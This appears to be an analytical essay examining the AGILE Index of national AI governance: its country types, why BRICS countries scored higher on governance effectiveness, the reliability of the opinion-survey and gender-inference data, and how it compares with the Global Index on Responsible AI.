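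### The mismatch type in the 2025 edition

The second edition comes closer to testing the principle. Zeng and colleagues sort its 40 countries into four types, including "Governance Shortfallers", where AI development has outpaced governance instruments. This type includes Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, none of which were in the 2024 sample.

Zeng and colleagues don't say how large a mismatch must be for a country to count as a shortfaller. Ireland's inclusion is puzzling because, as an EU member, it should get full marks for a general AI law. Its shortfall presumably comes from other instruments, such as national standards or impact assessments.

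France, South Korea and Canada have the opposite mismatch, with strong governance instruments but relatively less AI research and development. The AGILE Index 2024 calls them "Governance Overachievers". This mismatch might be a problem if governance should match development and too much of it can hold back innovation. The label suggests that the team regards extra governance as an achievement, which is defensible but differs from the principle of matching governance to development.

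The types also changed a lot between editions. In 2024, China, the United States and the United Kingdom stood out for their weak governance environments. In 2025 they were "All-round Leaders" with similarly high scores on all four pillars, although recorded incidents had roughly doubled. The larger sample and the new readiness indicators may explain much of this change, so the new label doesn't necessarily mean that the unusual pressure found in the first edition has eased.

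## Why the BRICS countries scored higher on governance effectiveness

The BRICS countries had fewer governance instruments than the high-income countries but averaged 51 on governance effectiveness, compared with 44 for the high-income group (a gap of 6.5 points before rounding). It was the only pillar on which the BRICS countries scored higher. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lead to three of the pillar's six dimensions: public understanding of AI, public trust in it and inclusion in its development. The other three cover open models and data, research on AI governance, and work that applies AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None of the six dimensions measures whether a law or policy has reduced harm.

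### How much of the lead comes from China and India

China scored 82 and India 66, the two highest effectiveness scores among the 14 countries. The five BRICS countries averaged 51, which means Brazil, Russia and South Africa averaged about 36.

| Group | Average effectiveness score |
|---|---|
| BRICS group | 51 |
| High-income group | 44 |
| BRICS group without China (calculated) | 43 |
| Brazil, Russia and South Africa (calculated) | 36 |

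The BRICS lead disappears if China is excluded. If India is also excluded, the remaining BRICS countries are about eight points behind the high-income group. The lead therefore comes mostly from China and, to a lesser extent, India, rather than from a general strength of the BRICS countries.

China's score also partly reflects the size of its AI sector. The indicator for open models and datasets counts the total number released, without adjusting for population or GDP, and the research indicators also depend partly on totals. China's size already raises its score in the development pillar.

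### What the opinion surveys found

Attitudes to AI do differ between the two groups. Much of the evidence comes from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries. It covered 12 of AGILE's 14 countries, all except Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Two of its results count toward the trust score:

| Country | Agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Expect AI to make life better (average of 13 areas) |
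|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 78% |
| India | 71% | 71% |
| Brazil | 57% | 70% |
| South Africa | 57% | 60% |
| Russia | 53% | 52% |
| Italy | 50% | 52% |
| Japan | 42% | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 38% | 50% |
| Germany | 37% | 52% |
| United States | 35% | 49% |
| Canada | 32% | 42% |
| France | 31% | 46% |

On the question about benefits and drawbacks, each of the five BRICS countries was more positive than any of the seven high-income countries. The BRICS average was 63%, compared with 38% for the high-income countries. The gap in expectations was smaller, and Russians were no more optimistic than Germans or Italians.

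The expectation figures are averages of answers about separate areas of life, although Zeng and colleagues describe them as the share of people who think AI will improve life. The answers varied a lot between areas. In China, 93% expected AI to improve transportation for them and their families, but only 48% expected it to improve employment.

The samples probably exaggerate the difference between the BRICS and high-income countries. Ipsos surveyed people online and warns that its samples in Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. It gives no such warning for the seven high-income countries. Across the 28 countries, 59% of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated. But that 14-point difference is well short of the 25 points between the BRICS and high-income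 countries, so sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The survey was also old by the time the index came out. Ipsos conducted it in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Attitudes shifted suddenly between the company's 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026). The broad pattern seems to have held despite this shift, as Zeng and colleagues used Ipsos data from 2024 in the second edition and still found that awareness, trust and optimism tended to be lower in richer countries.

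### The link between awareness and trust

Zeng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between public awareness of AI and trust in it, and suggest that people trust AI more when they know more about its uses. Their awareness figures come from a survey by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, which asked people whether they knew of existing or upcoming AI applications in various settings.

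The correlation depends on very few countries. The chart has 12 figures for expectations and 11 for awareness. Singapore had the highest awareness, at just over 70%, but no figure for expectations, so at most ten countries can have both. These fall into two clusters. China, India, Brazil and South Africa are at 60% or above on both measures, while every other country is between 42% and 53%. Anything that separates the clusters, such as income or recent economic growth, could produce a high correlation even if awareness had no effect on trust.

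Across all 28 countries it surveyed, Ipsos found a similar but weaker link between the share of people who said they understood AI and the share who trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies, with a correlation of about 0.59. More people claimed a good understanding in Russia (75%) than in China (67%), but far fewer expressed trust (52% against 76%).

Some of AGILE's data on public understanding have little to do with how well people understand AI. One item counts the areas of life that people expect AI to change most. South Africans named 4.2 areas on average, and Japanese respondents named 2.0.

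### Should trust count as a result of governance?

There is a reasonable case for including trust. Good rules should make AI systems safer and easier to scrutinize, and people who notice this may come to trust them. UNESCO's Recommendation, which Zeng and colleagues cite for this dimension, says that transparency can foster trust. Widespread distrust could be a sign that people have seen AI cause harm that nobody put right.

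However, people can also trust AI that is poorly governed. They may have heard little about its failures or associate new technology with rising living standards. Good governance could even reduce trust for a while if it forces companies to disclose problems the public didn't know about. An opinion survey can't show whether the systems people trust deserve that trust. Ipsos found that 75% of respondents in China expected AI to improve their freedom and legal rights, compared with 16% in the United States, but these expectations are weak evidence of how well either country protects those rights.

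The AGILE Index's own results support the objection. If governance instruments produced trust, one would expect more trust in the high-income group, which scored much higher on instruments. The surveys found less trust there. Income, culture and the media could be hiding a positive effect of governance, but the index contains no evidence of one. Until such evidence exists, trust is better treated as useful background than as a measure of effectiveness.

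Half of the trust dimension concerns companies' attitudes to adopting AI, not the public's, and the team measured these by how many companies were deploying or exploring it. A country can therefore gain points for governance effectiveness because its companies adopt AI quickly, whatever rules they follow.

In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues changed the dimension's name to "AI Social Acceptance", which is more accurate. They also added questions about whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their data and that AI will not discriminate. These questions are closer to what governance is supposed to achieve, although they still measure opinion.

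### Women in AI research

The inclusion dimension covers the gender balance among AI paper authors and among graduates, as well as internet use by older and poorer people. Zeng and colleagues later found that internet use in these groups generally rises with national income, so the BRICS advantage on inclusion probably came from the two gender indicators.

In the first edition, about one in five AI researchers was a woman. China had the most even balance, with 1.2 male authors for each female author, followed by Singapore with 2.0 and Italy with 2.9. The ratio was 7.1 in Germany and 9.7 in Japan.

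Zeng and colleagues used software that infers an author's gender from their name. In China it classified 32% of authors as men and 27% as women, and could not classify the other 41%. The published ratio of men to women, 1.2, excludes the unclassified authors. Chinese names are especially hard to classify when written in Latin letters, because this removes the characters that often suggest gender. Singapore had the second-largest unclassified share, about 32%, while the other 12 countries had between 3% and 16%.

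For the scores, the team assumed that 22.9% of unclassified authors were women. This raises women's share of authors in China from 27% to about 36% (27 + 0.229 × 41) and gives a ratio of roughly 1.7 men per woman. China's high rank is more reliable than the exact ratio. Even if all the unclassified authors were men, China's ratio would be 2.7, still slightly better than Italy's, provided the software classified the other names correctly.

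It is less clear that any of this reflects AI governance, because who becomes an AI researcher depends heavily on schools, universities and the job market. Zeng and colleagues also found a weak negative correlation between gender balance in AI research and the World Economic Forum's measure of gender equality in society. They call this counterintuitive and ask for more research, which is sensible given the small sample and the problem with names.

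### Open models and research on development

China and the United States were far ahead on openness. Each had released more than 300 of the 1,000 most influential models on Hugging Face and more than 300 of the top 1,000 datasets. India stood out on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, with about 49,000 AI-related contributions, though only around 1.2% of them went to popular software packages. Sharing models and code can help outsiders inspect AI systems, but it can also help people misuse them, and the index only gives credit for the sharing.

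The United States and China also produced more than half of the papers on using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. Health, industry and education were the most common subjects. China had a noticeably smaller share of documented applications than of papers, while India had a larger one, particularly in work on poverty, gender equality and clean water. The United States accounted for 43% of the applications.

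### The share of AI papers about governance

Zeng and colleagues put the share of AI papers that concern governance at 3–4% in the first edition, and the second edition gives a figure of about 14% for 2024. The two editions counted different things, so the difference can't be read as a fourfold increase.

For the first edition, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then used language models to group similar papers and remove irrelevant ones. The second step mattered because "policy" in AI can also mean the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For the second edition, the team searched only titles, but with a broader list of terms that included "transparency" and "privacy", so a technical paper on keeping training data private could now count as governance research.

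The new method gives 10.4% for 2020, about three times the first edition's figure. The share rose to 14.4% in 2025 by the same method, so it grew much less than a comparison of the two editions suggests.

The first edition's figure of 3–4% for the governance share of AI papers is doubtful because it conflicts with other numbers in the report. Zeng and colleagues count more than 140,000 governance papers from the 14 countries, but elsewhere give a total of just over one million AI papers, which would make the share nearly 14%. The two totals may come from different databases, but Zeng and colleagues don't explain the mismatch.

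### Comparison with later results

In the second edition, middle-income countries had a smaller lead on effectiveness, averaging 46 to high-income countries' 43. The new indicators and larger sample may explain why the lead shrank. India had the second-highest effectiveness score in the first edition, but in the second Zeng and colleagues place it among countries with relatively low scores on all four pillars. Such a large change in so short a time probably has more to do with the measurements than with Indian governance.

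The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, gives the opposite ranking of richer and poorer countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and reports an average score of 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. The two results can both be right, because government policies and initiatives make up 60% of the Global Index score before penalties, which makes it closer to AGILE's governance instruments than to its effectiveness pillar.

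Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) write in *Global Index on Responsible AI* that their index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives, or how AI affects people in practice. But it does look for evidence that governments have acted on their policies. Adams and colleagues found such evidence in 55% of the cases where a policy was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. This gives reason to doubt that poorer countries generally put their AI policies into practice better, although the Global South is much broader than BRICS.

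The index also reduces a country's score by 4% to 10% if researchers document government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. They found at least one such use in each of 35 countries. AGILE's effectiveness pillar has no comparable deduction.
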